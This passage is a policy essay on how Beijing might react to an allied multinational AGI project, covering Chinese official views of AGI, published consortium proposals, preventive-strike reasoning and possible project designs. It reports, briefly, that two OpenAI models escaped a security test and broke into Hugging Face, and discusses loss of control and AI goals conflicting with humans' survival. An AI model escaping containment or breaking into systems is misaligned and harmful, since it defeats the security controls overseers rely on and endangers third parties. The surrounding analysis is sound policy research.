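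The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. The planners encourage work on AI agents, robots and a few other technologies, and add that China should "explore" paths to AGI. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* noted that the AGI reference takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

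Another commenter doubted that the plan mentions AGI. The Chinese term, *tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many different tasks. The term also appears in China's 2017 AI plan. Depending on how it is translated, Beijing appears either to have pursued AGI for nine years or to have shown almost no official interest in it.

Xi himself has sometimes spoken of AI as one industry among several, as in July 2025, when he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Grouping AI with electric cars suggests that he did not expect it to decide the contest with the US. But he was complaining about wasteful duplication, and someone who believed in AGI might also object to spreading chips across thirty provinces.

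Party theorists use similar language. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, a party journal, that AI was ultimately a new "production tool", and that mythical ideas about it could lead to strategic misjudgement. In September Zhou Li wrote for a Beijing reading club that AI was first of all an advanced technological tool.

Marxists consider the tools of production very important, though, and the party teaches that China's century of humiliation followed from its failure to industrialise when the West did. An industrial view of AI can therefore still involve very high stakes. The main difference is urgency, because a country that falls behind in an industrial revolution may have decades to catch up, while one facing a rival's decisive advantage may have only months.

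Several Western analysts find little sign of such urgency. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in September 2025, reported that most influential Chinese policy advisers didn't think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found no sign of a major state investment resembling the Manhattan Project. In February 2026 the China analyst Kyle Chan found this apparent lack of urgency puzzling, because Beijing and Washington largely agree on what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) describes Chinese officials as preoccupied with adoption and state control.

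Chinese companies give their leading models away, which is the best behavioural evidence that Beijing doesn't think these models are close to a decisive weapon. A government that thought so would surely stop companies from releasing them. Zhou lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as leading Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, including Americans. Xi promoted open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and said that AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

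Beijing may be starting to see AGI as decisive. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that Chinese lab leaders denied any official pressure to close their models, even though press reports said Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. If the final version of the October 2026 draft export list stops companies from publishing their best weights, that will be stronger evidence of a change of mind than any speech, though Beijing could also just be protecting a valuable export.

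### AGI as a strategic prize

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest case for the opposite view. It relies heavily on two study sessions Xi held with the Politburo. In October 2018, he called AI a "key strategic lever" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model brought China close to the frontier, he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", in the foundation's translation.

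The translator added the word "decisive". Xi's phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, means getting in early and gaining an edge. His study sessions on AI show that he thinks it matters a great deal to national power. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy under the industry ministry, made the same point in the party journal *Qiushi* in May 2026, calling AI's development a "strategic question". But a study session doesn't show that leaders expect a technology to settle the contest between great powers, since Xi also held sessions on blockchain in 2019 and quantum technology in 2020.

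The foundation also describes considerable local spending. Beijing's city government backed an institute for AGI in 2020 and published measures to promote AGI in 2023. That December a contest in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui drew over 300 teams. This shows that officials will pay for things called AGI, but they use the term for different things. The foundation counts an industry ministry instruction about "general large models" for factories, which sounds more like AI Plus.

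Even the head of Beijing's AGI institute, Zhu Song-Chun, isn't racing towards the AGI that American companies talk about. His best-known creation is Tong Tong, a simulated child who started with toys on a desktop and now does household chores and solves problems in a virtual town. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he says that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money. Hannas, Chang and Chou find in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring similar approaches, in which an AI learns from its surroundings. These researchers may well be serious about general intelligence, but a government that expected a rival to win within a few years would probably not rely on this approach.

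Chinese companies are closer to the American view. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also talks about AGI, though Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, treats the two men as exceptions. By late 2026 more had joined them. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If he's right, these companies expect very capable systems but not the huge gap in ability that would make a lead decisive.

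Security officials come closest to treating AI as a prize. In a September article, Chen Yixin called it an arena for great-power rivalry. In November Fu Xiaoqiang, who runs a think tank linked to the Chinese intelligence services, wrote that security competition was shifting from equipment to algorithms. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain their adversaries, and told leaders to prepare for the worst. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

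Yet Fu's main proposal was a national network for detecting risks, and he worried about deepfakes, cyberattacks and broken supply chains. He described AI as making many kinds of conflict worse rather than as one system that would win them all.

Beijing might also have a secret AGI project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China could conceal big computing clusters at aluminium smelters or near dams, and set modest public targets to avoid alarming Washington. The author, Barath Harithas, inferred this from what a sensible Chinese planner would do. His argument is a reason to be cautious about concluding that no project exists because none is visible, but it isn't evidence of a hidden one.

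### Reactions to American national projects

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

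No senior Chinese leader appears to have responded to the commission's report or the Genesis Mission in a way that reveals their view of AGI. We can't infer much from this, because the commission could only make a recommendation, and the Genesis Mission is about using AI in science, which is also the first area of AI Plus. But ten months after the commission's report, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still saw no Chinese equivalent, so American talk of a crash programme evidently hadn't been enough to start one in China.

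Zhou's essay gives a better idea of how such projects look from China. Zhou describes Stargate, a private American plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, as something Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is promoting to consolidate the US advantage. The essay also mentions talks in which leading AI companies would put about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. Its readers may think the US already has a national AI project. If so, a formal one would shock them less than Americans expect.

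Zhou also noticed that the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and took this as a sign of deep conflict within the American government over who controls AI. A consortium would suggest that the conflict had ended.

### More capable models and official alarm in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days Zhong Yan published a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website that treated loss of control as a real danger. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for the incident but insisted that countries should keep developing AI and govern it better.

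*Qiushi* went further on 16 November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article included no call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view, not a change in policy.

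The journal seems to accept the first condition for a decisive advantage, since an AI that could threaten human survival would have to be extremely capable. It doubts the second, because an AGI that nobody can control gives its owner no advantage. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had made a similar point in a February interview with People's Daily, saying that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation but making it safe would. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

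If Chinese leaders think this way, they have a reason to oppose a consortium, and that reason has little to do with containment. They might fear an accident as much as American dominance, and they might want to join or at least inspect the project more than they want to punish its members.

Policy has changed less than the rhetoric. In October 2026 the party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines with 19 measures. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* (2026) reports that the guidelines combine a wider AI Plus initiative with systems for monitoring AI and responding to emergencies. The AI dialogue with Washington hasn't visibly changed official thinking either. The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation", referring to the American term "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand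 Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This polite response doesn't show that Chinese diplomats believe in superintelligence.

### Whose view would shape the response

Xi would make the final decision. Among the other leaders, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang probably matters most. Harithas notes that Ding leads both the party's science and technology commission and its group on semiconductors, and is the only trained engineer on the Politburo Standing Committee. In a January 2025 speech at Davos, cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Ding compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work.

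Below them, the planning and industry ministries run AI Plus and would probably manage any attempt to catch up with a consortium. The commerce ministry would mainly handle retaliation, while the security ministry and the armed forces would tell Xi how dangerous the project was. Xi would therefore hear about a consortium partly from the officials most inclined to see AI as a struggle between great powers. Their advice may not reflect the emphasis on factories and hospitals in Chinese AI plans.

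Scholars such as Zeng and Zhu can influence how officials think, but they don't decide how China responds. Companies can reach leaders more directly. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) reports that leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings after DeepSeek's success. If the heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek tell Xi that AGI is coming, he may take them more seriously than he would an American, because he needs them to build it.

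### How a consortium could change Chinese minds

If several rich democracies pooled their chips, electricity and best researchers to build AGI, Chinese leaders who were unsure how much AGI mattered might conclude that those governments knew something they didn't. Founding the project could therefore soon make Premise 4 false, even if it had been true until then.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI would be decisive. It also thinks there is a 60% chance that the US and its allies would found a consortium if they had good evidence that AGI would be decisive, and a 20% chance if they didn't. The founding of a consortium would then triple Beijing's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, raising its estimate to 25%. If Beijing instead thought that lobbying by AI companies made a consortium almost as likely without such evidence, say 50%, its estimate would rise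 only to about 12%.

Chinese observers have already seen heavy American spending on AI and have not concluded that AGI would be decisive. Harithas, using industry data, expected the US to have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. But private spending can be explained without assuming that AGI would be decisive, since, as Zhu said, companies talk about AGI to attract investors. Governments don't need to impress investors, so a treaty and a large public budget would be harder to dismiss. Governments listen to companies, though, and Chinese experts have already attributed Amodei's proposals to commercial self-interest.

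The closest precedent is China's response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space, that President Reagan announced in March 1983. Three years later, four senior Chinese scientists worried about this and similar foreign programmes wrote to Deng Xiaoping, urging China to keep up with strategic high technology. Deng approved the idea within two days, and it became the 863 Programme, which funded Chinese work on lasers, space, computing and other fields for decades. The US never built the shield Reagan had described, so China's response didn't depend on the American attempt succeeding.

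AlphaGo is a more famous but less similar case. Google DeepMind's program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016 and Ke Jie, China's best player, in May 2017. Two months later China published its national AI plan. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018), and *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) described high-level military seminars on what AlphaGo meant for war. Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to Singer and Sheehan. But Beijing was already working on AI policy before the matches, so AlphaGo probably sped up a change that was coming anyway.

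ChatGPT had a similar effect in November 2022. The Politburo discussed AGI in April 2023, according to Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025). That month regulators published draft rules that would have required AI companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which was practically impossible. By July they had softened the rules. Singer and Sheehan attribute this partly to the shock of falling behind and partly to the American chip controls of October 2022, which at the time seemed to threaten the existence of advanced Chinese AI. But youth unemployment had reached 21.3% and the government badly wanted growth, so it's impossible to say how much of the change came from the controls.

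AlphaGo and ChatGPT visibly worked, whereas a new consortium would have nothing to show for years, which makes it more like Reagan's proposed missile shield. In all these cases Beijing responded mainly by investing or by helping its own companies, and it didn't punish the US for having shown that the technology mattered. This gives some support to the low-provocation argument. The support is weaker if AGI really would be decisive, because a country that expects to lose such a race has reasons to consider more than investment, including a preventive attack.

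The founders of an allied AGI project would have some control over what it signals to Beijing, because Chinese leaders would hear what they tell Congress and allied parliaments. To get money, the founders would be tempted to promise that the first country to build AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty", which Harithas says American strategic planners already imagine.

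## What a formal joint AGI project would add

Premise 4 of the low-provocation argument is that a consortium would be another act of the same kind as the chip rules. No such project exists, so any test of the premise has to use the proposals that researchers and company heads have published. These proposals differ greatly in how they would treat China, and Beijing could accept some much more easily than others.

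### What the proposals offer China

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is the most detailed proposal. Forethought modelled the project on Intelsat and drafted a plain-English treaty for it. The nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, using training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than there would otherwise be.

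The US would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. The treaty reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies would get no votes.

China is not among the proposed founders because the author assumes the US would refuse to include it. But the treaty invites China to join later, and the founding group leaves out Taiwan to make that more likely. If China stayed outside, it could be in good standing as long as it attacked no members and verifiably trained no model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without permission. It would then get access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. China has about 17% of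 the world's population and would receive roughly 1% of the equity free. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

These terms are less generous than they look. Only members could buy chips at least as good as Nvidia's H100, so if China stayed outside the project, it would lose the H200s that Washington now licenses, even if it behaved well. The founders would also decide which countries were in good standing, and could turn away an applicant that was willing to pay and obey the rules. Both decisions would take two thirds of the votes, and the founders would hold 67%, so China couldn't block them even if it bought every share on sale.

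The author tentatively favours the project, expects many of the details to be wrong, and has no current plans to take the research further.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in October 2023. It would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The aim was safety rather than beating China, and a global moratorium would hardly work unless China signed it. But the paper set aside political feasibility, so it offers little guidance on what to do if China refused. Miotti has since moved further towards stopping development. In 2024 he co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan that begins by preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

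In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" without a joint laboratory. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries preferred to stop competing.

Amodei still holds most of this view. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, again calls for a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. It adds mutual defence, including AI-powered drones and classified compute. Less friendly countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually will join. If it doesn't, he wants democracies to be in the strongest position "to contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression".

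American officials have spent years denying that they want to contain China, but the head of a leading American AI company used the word to describe a goal. Readers outside China also noticed the tone. The Decoder published *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* about three months before the Global Times used the same phrase about his next essay.

He has changed his mind most clearly about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company and limits agreed among democracies, and ends with trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He still opposed any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the US. His latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), sets out principles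 for AI legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them.

Amodei and Forethought would both let China join eventually, but on very different conditions. Forethought asks China to stop training the largest models on its own. Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, which Chinese leaders would take as a demand to change how they govern. Because the Communist Party fears Western subversion, it would probably see that invitation as a threat.

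### Building AGI compared with withholding chips

The escalation argument's main objection to premise 4 is that a consortium would build a new capability and not just withhold chips.

American companies are already trying to build AGI, though, and some of them openly describe their work as a contest with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against an American bid for AI dominance. In May 2026, Anthropic published a paper saying that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their large advantage in compute.

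A consortium would therefore add only the difference between what it could do and what the companies would have done anyway.

That difference could still be large. If the biggest training runs keep growing roughly fourfold a year, a run three times larger than the trend would arrive about 10 months early, and one ten times larger about 20 months early. China would face the same capability sooner and have less time to catch up. This assumes that governments wouldn't waste the extra compute, and a Forethought paper warns that a bureaucratic project might fall behind its competitors.

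A joint project's secrecy may matter more than its size. Chinese developers learn a great deal from models that American companies sell to the public, sometimes through distillation. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Beijing might be content to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then trying to put it to better use. A consortium that kept its best models in guarded data centres, and stopped members from training rival models, would close off that strategy. Private companies haven't restricted their models this way, because they need customers.

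A formal joint project would change the aim less than the escalation argument claims, because the aim already exists. It would also change scale and access, but how much depends on the project's design.

### Government control and binding treaties

Another claimed difference is that governments would take charge, but they are already heavily involved. Washington funds AI research, tests frontier models and decides who may buy the chips. In June Amodei welcomed an executive order that gave the US government a somewhat larger role, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Some Chinese writers already see private plans such as Stargate as part of a national effort.

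Ownership would still matter because, as Mueller points out, Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory. Forethought's design would remove much of that doubt by giving the US government 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone.

Government control also makes it possible to give China some reassurances that a company can't, such as a promise that the US will never use the model against it. Forethought's draft treaty includes this promise, though Beijing may not believe it.

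Another claimed difference is that a joint project would have a binding treaty. The pressure on Pax Silica members to commit themselves, which is the usual counterexample, concerns supply chains and hasn't produced binding duties. Forethought's proposed treaty would bar members from training large models outside the project, and its author hopes they would also stop supplying countries not in good standing. With four chip-supplying countries among the founders, a treaty could turn today's separate export rules into a joint embargo that no single member could easily relax.

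However, the treaty would restrict the US too. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the founders and two thirds of the votes, so any four of the eight allies could block them. The allies' leaders would hold kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would keep part of the encrypted model. Mueller mentions in a footnote that a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing if allies seemed likely to moderate American intentions.

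Beijing would have to believe that Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea or New Zealand would defy Washington on the most important question in world politics. It might think this unlikely but worth encouraging. If so, it would have a reason to court those countries, as it has courted the signatories of Pax Silica, because punishing them would be unlikely to win their votes.

Whether a treaty makes the project more provocative depends on whom it restrains. For Beijing, an agreement that mainly obliges allies to cut off China is worse than an American project, but one that gives the allies a real veto could be better.

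### Whether anyone could trade it away

Washington could trade the affiliates rule for rare earths in 2025, but it couldn't trade away a consortium, because nine governments would have signed the agreement, committed money and closed down competing projects.

The low-provocation side can answer that treaties can admit new members. A seat in the project would be worth far more to China than any chip licence, so the founders would have something new to trade. Treaties can also end, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did when the US left it in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Forethought's agreement is explicitly interim, and its members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came first.

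But membership is a useful concession only if China can count on getting it. Under the draft treaty, the founders could reject an applicant that met every published condition. In September, China Daily compared Amodei's plan for coordination among American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The same complaint would apply to a consortium whose founders wrote all the rules before inviting China.

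The five-year deadline would come too late to help. If AGI is decisive, its owners will have the advantage before they renegotiate, and the model's training can't be undone. China's bargaining position would be strongest before the project succeeded and might be very weak afterwards. This irreversibility is one of the better arguments against premise 4, because it distinguishes the project from a chip rule, which Washington can always relax later, letting China recover most of what it lost.

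### The case for attacking first

The last and most alarming claimed difference is that an AGI project has a moment at which it succeeds, while chip restrictions have no natural end. A rival that expects to lose might try to stop the project before that moment. Forethought's draft even provides for an expert committee to declare, if necessary, that AGI has been achieved.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it might destroy them. Rivals lose in both cases, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to interfere early. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then turn to cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if that failed. The authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They think it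 could keep the peace, because no state would try for dominance if it expected others to wreck the attempt. Founding a large government project would test whether that restraint holds.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar result through different reasoning. They accept, for the sake of argument, race supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then ask what a rational rival would do.

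A nuclear power is safe as long as it can strike back after an attack. If superintelligence could take away that ability, a rival would have to act before the project was finished. A cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories might remove the American lead without an all-out war, and the rival could hope that Washington wouldn't answer with nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a project to escape this danger:

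- Rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win.
- The project might stay secret, but its construction and power use would probably give it away.
- Rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but that requires a race so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

Espionage is another problem with racing to AGI. The US gains little from winning if China can steal the results, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

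### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race regardless. Their illustrative table gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Those last two numbers must be the wrong way round, because as printed they make holding back the better choice whatever the other state does.

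With the numbers swapped, a state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* expects a payoff of 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, which supports the authors' claim that verification could be far from perfect.

But this result depends on giving a state 0 if it holds back while its rival builds superintelligence, barely less than the 1 it would get from a race. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that being at an adversary's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state. If that outcome is worth −50 instead, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above about 86%. Verification would then have to be very good, and a consortium's assurances to Beijing equally convincing.

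Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attacked Amodei's entente on different grounds in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the entente would start a "suicide race" that both sides would lose if either built AGI. He wants the US and China to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, use controllable "tool AI" for almost everything, and hold AGI back until its developers can show it is safe.

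Tegmark also says that the entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race too. That is too strong, since China started no visible crash programme after an American commission called for one in 2024. His main point still bears on premise 4, because Chinese leaders who share his doubts about control would have a reason to stop a consortium even if they trusted its founders completely. One reader of his essay replied that the deeper disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule, which Amodei seems to fear more.

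### Reasons to doubt that China would attack

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon rejects the assumption behind the whole argument, that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. He argues that a defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver weapons by unusual means, and that an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a China with well-protected nuclear forces could survive losing the race.

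Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly doubts Amodei's claims, asking how a small lead in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

Chinese leaders could believe in a decisive advantage even if Fearon and Bauschard are correct, and they would act on that belief. Mueller makes this point, but he also gives several reasons why they might not attack the American AI industry. A fast follower would rather steal the research than destroy it. The industry is large and scattered, so a few small strikes wouldn't cripple it, and large ones would risk a war with the United States. Governments usually avoid risks of that size, although Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a desperate government that took one.

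He worries more about covert action, which takes fewer resources and is harder to trace. A saboteur who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation.

An allied project would be riskier for China to attack but easier to spy on. Forethought proposes putting half the project's data centres outside the US, so a missile campaign would have to hit several American allies and would probably bring them into the war. More governments would also mean more officials and engineers for Chinese intelligence to recruit. By Katzke and Futerman's logic, a consortium that is easier to spy on gives China less reason to use force.

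The chip supply is more vulnerable because it still depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that a winner-takes-all view of AI raises the risk of conflict between the US and China, possibly over Taiwan. A consortium that depended on Taiwanese factories would give Beijing another reason to consider acting against them.

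Experts also disagree about whether it is dangerous for rivals to see how close AGI is. Sarah Kreps argues that a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is would be riskier, and she thinks a faster, more transparent race could be safer. A joint project that reported its progress might reduce that uncertainty. But if Beijing thinks an allied AGI would be fatal to it, knowing when to expect one would also help it decide when to act.

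There's little evidence to settle any of this. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which states that were behind regularly ended up in military conflict, but the players weren't risking real cities. The preventive argument gives good reason to expect that a consortium would attract more spying and sabotage than a private company does. It gives reason to expect an open attack only if China would believe that AGI would be decisive, that it couldn't catch up, and that a strike would delay the project long enough to matter.

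### Three designs

Some of this danger depends on choices that the founders could make. The table compares three versions.

| Design | Claimed differences that remain | What Beijing could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Closed project with military uses | All five | The location and rough size of the data centres |
| Closed civilian project that shares benefits | All five, but with lower stakes for outsiders | Whether the promised money and model access arrive |
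| Project open to China, with eased chip rules | Government control and treaties; the others shrink as China's entry becomes more likely | Chip deliveries and entry terms at first, and the project itself after joining |

Premise 4 fails badly for the closed military version, which would combine a joint laboratory with something like Amodei's mutual defence. The project would build a dominant capability for the armed forces of countries already focused on China, under a treaty that excluded China. Beijing could see the buildings and their power supply by satellite, but it could not see what the models in a classified cluster could do. To reassure Beijing, the founders might offer to leave their data centres vulnerable to attack, an idea that Mueller links to *Superintelligence Strategy*. He thinks this would be hard to arrange, because private companies own most of the American AI industry.

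Sharing the benefits of a civilian project would reduce what China stood to lose. But the same model that designs drugs could help plan a cyberattack, and Beijing couldn't check whether anyone had given the Pentagon a copy. Inspectors of a civilian nuclear programme can measure the fuel and notice if some is missing, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a model.

The same problem appears in research on arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements work best when inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on building superintelligence could meet these conditions, because training it would take enormous data centres unlike ordinary ones. A promise to build AGI and use it only for civilian purposes wouldn't meet them, since the point of the project would be to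 spread the technology through the economy. In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in general in a "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that leading states and companies could agree to make military systems visibly distinct, for example with separate hardware.

Beijing would therefore judge a civilian project mainly by what China gained from it. China could see whether it was receiving profits, model access and chips, but the founders could withdraw them at any time. Mueller notes that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Forethought's "good standing" condition works this way, but the founders would decide who had behaved well. Having a neutral panel decide would make the offer more believable, as would a guarantee that China could keep buying the chips it can buy today.

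The open project is the only one that could lower Beijing's hostility. The founders might publish a short list of conditions, such as a limit on training runs and inspection of the largest data centres, and commit to admitting any country that met them. Washington could relax its chip rules in stages as China complied, and Beijing could count the chips as they arrived. After joining, Beijing could hold a kill switch and part of the encrypted model, as the founders do in Forethought's plan, which would let it stop the other members from using AGI against it.

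Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that international collaboration is the rational American response to China's progress. But many people in Washington would see the open design as a gift to a rival. China could take the first batches of chips, improve its own models and then refuse to join. Releasing the chips in small stages would limit that loss but also make the offer less attractive. Inspection is another obstacle, because both governments would have to let foreigners into data centres that may also be used for secret work.

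Beijing might refuse even a generous offer, because joining would mean giving up independent frontier training and accepting a junior position in an American-led body. It might also prefer to promote its own organisation, WAICO. An invitation it was certain to reject would reassure nobody, so the founders would do better to negotiate the conditions with China before signing anything, though that would give Beijing a chance to delay the project.

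Allied governments may also struggle to keep to the design they announce. A project founded as civilian could take on military customers after the first crisis, and Chinese planners would probably assume from the start that it would.

### Launching during a truce or after its collapse

A launch during the truce would probably draw a milder response at first. Beijing would have tariff relief and planned summits to protect, as it did in November 2026, when it did not respond to the remote-access rule. The two governments would also be talking. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) notes that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their September meeting. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested using the September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research.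 The founders could use the same talks to explain a project before announcing it and to discuss terms for China's entry.

Beijing could learn more from a launch during good relations, because it would suggest that Trump no longer restrained the hawks. If Chinese leaders had no warning, they might treat the launch as a betrayal and let the truce lapse. Their milder first response could then give way to a worse one within months.

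If the truce had already collapsed, the same announcement would surprise nobody. Beijing might also have already used its strongest economic measures, as it largely had against Australia before AUKUS, so the project might cause little additional retaliation. The low-provocation argument is strongest in this situation, but a mistake would also be most dangerous, because the two governments might no longer be talking and each would expect the worst from the other.

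The project's design also affects when it could start. A closed project could start during either a truce or a trade war. An open one needs a working relationship with China, because Congress would be very unlikely to relax chip rules in the middle of a trade war. The current truce ends far too soon for nine countries to negotiate a treaty, let alone agree terms with China, so the founders would need a longer truce or would have to start without one.

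How close AGI seems when the project launches may matter more than the truce. If AGI looked ten years away, China could respond by investing, as it did after Reagan announced his missile shield, and an attack would make little sense. If it looked one year away, investment would come too late and the case for a preventive attack would be strongest. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably bring what he calls "powerful AI". If governments wait for proof that he is right before founding a consortium, they will found it when it alarms Beijing most.
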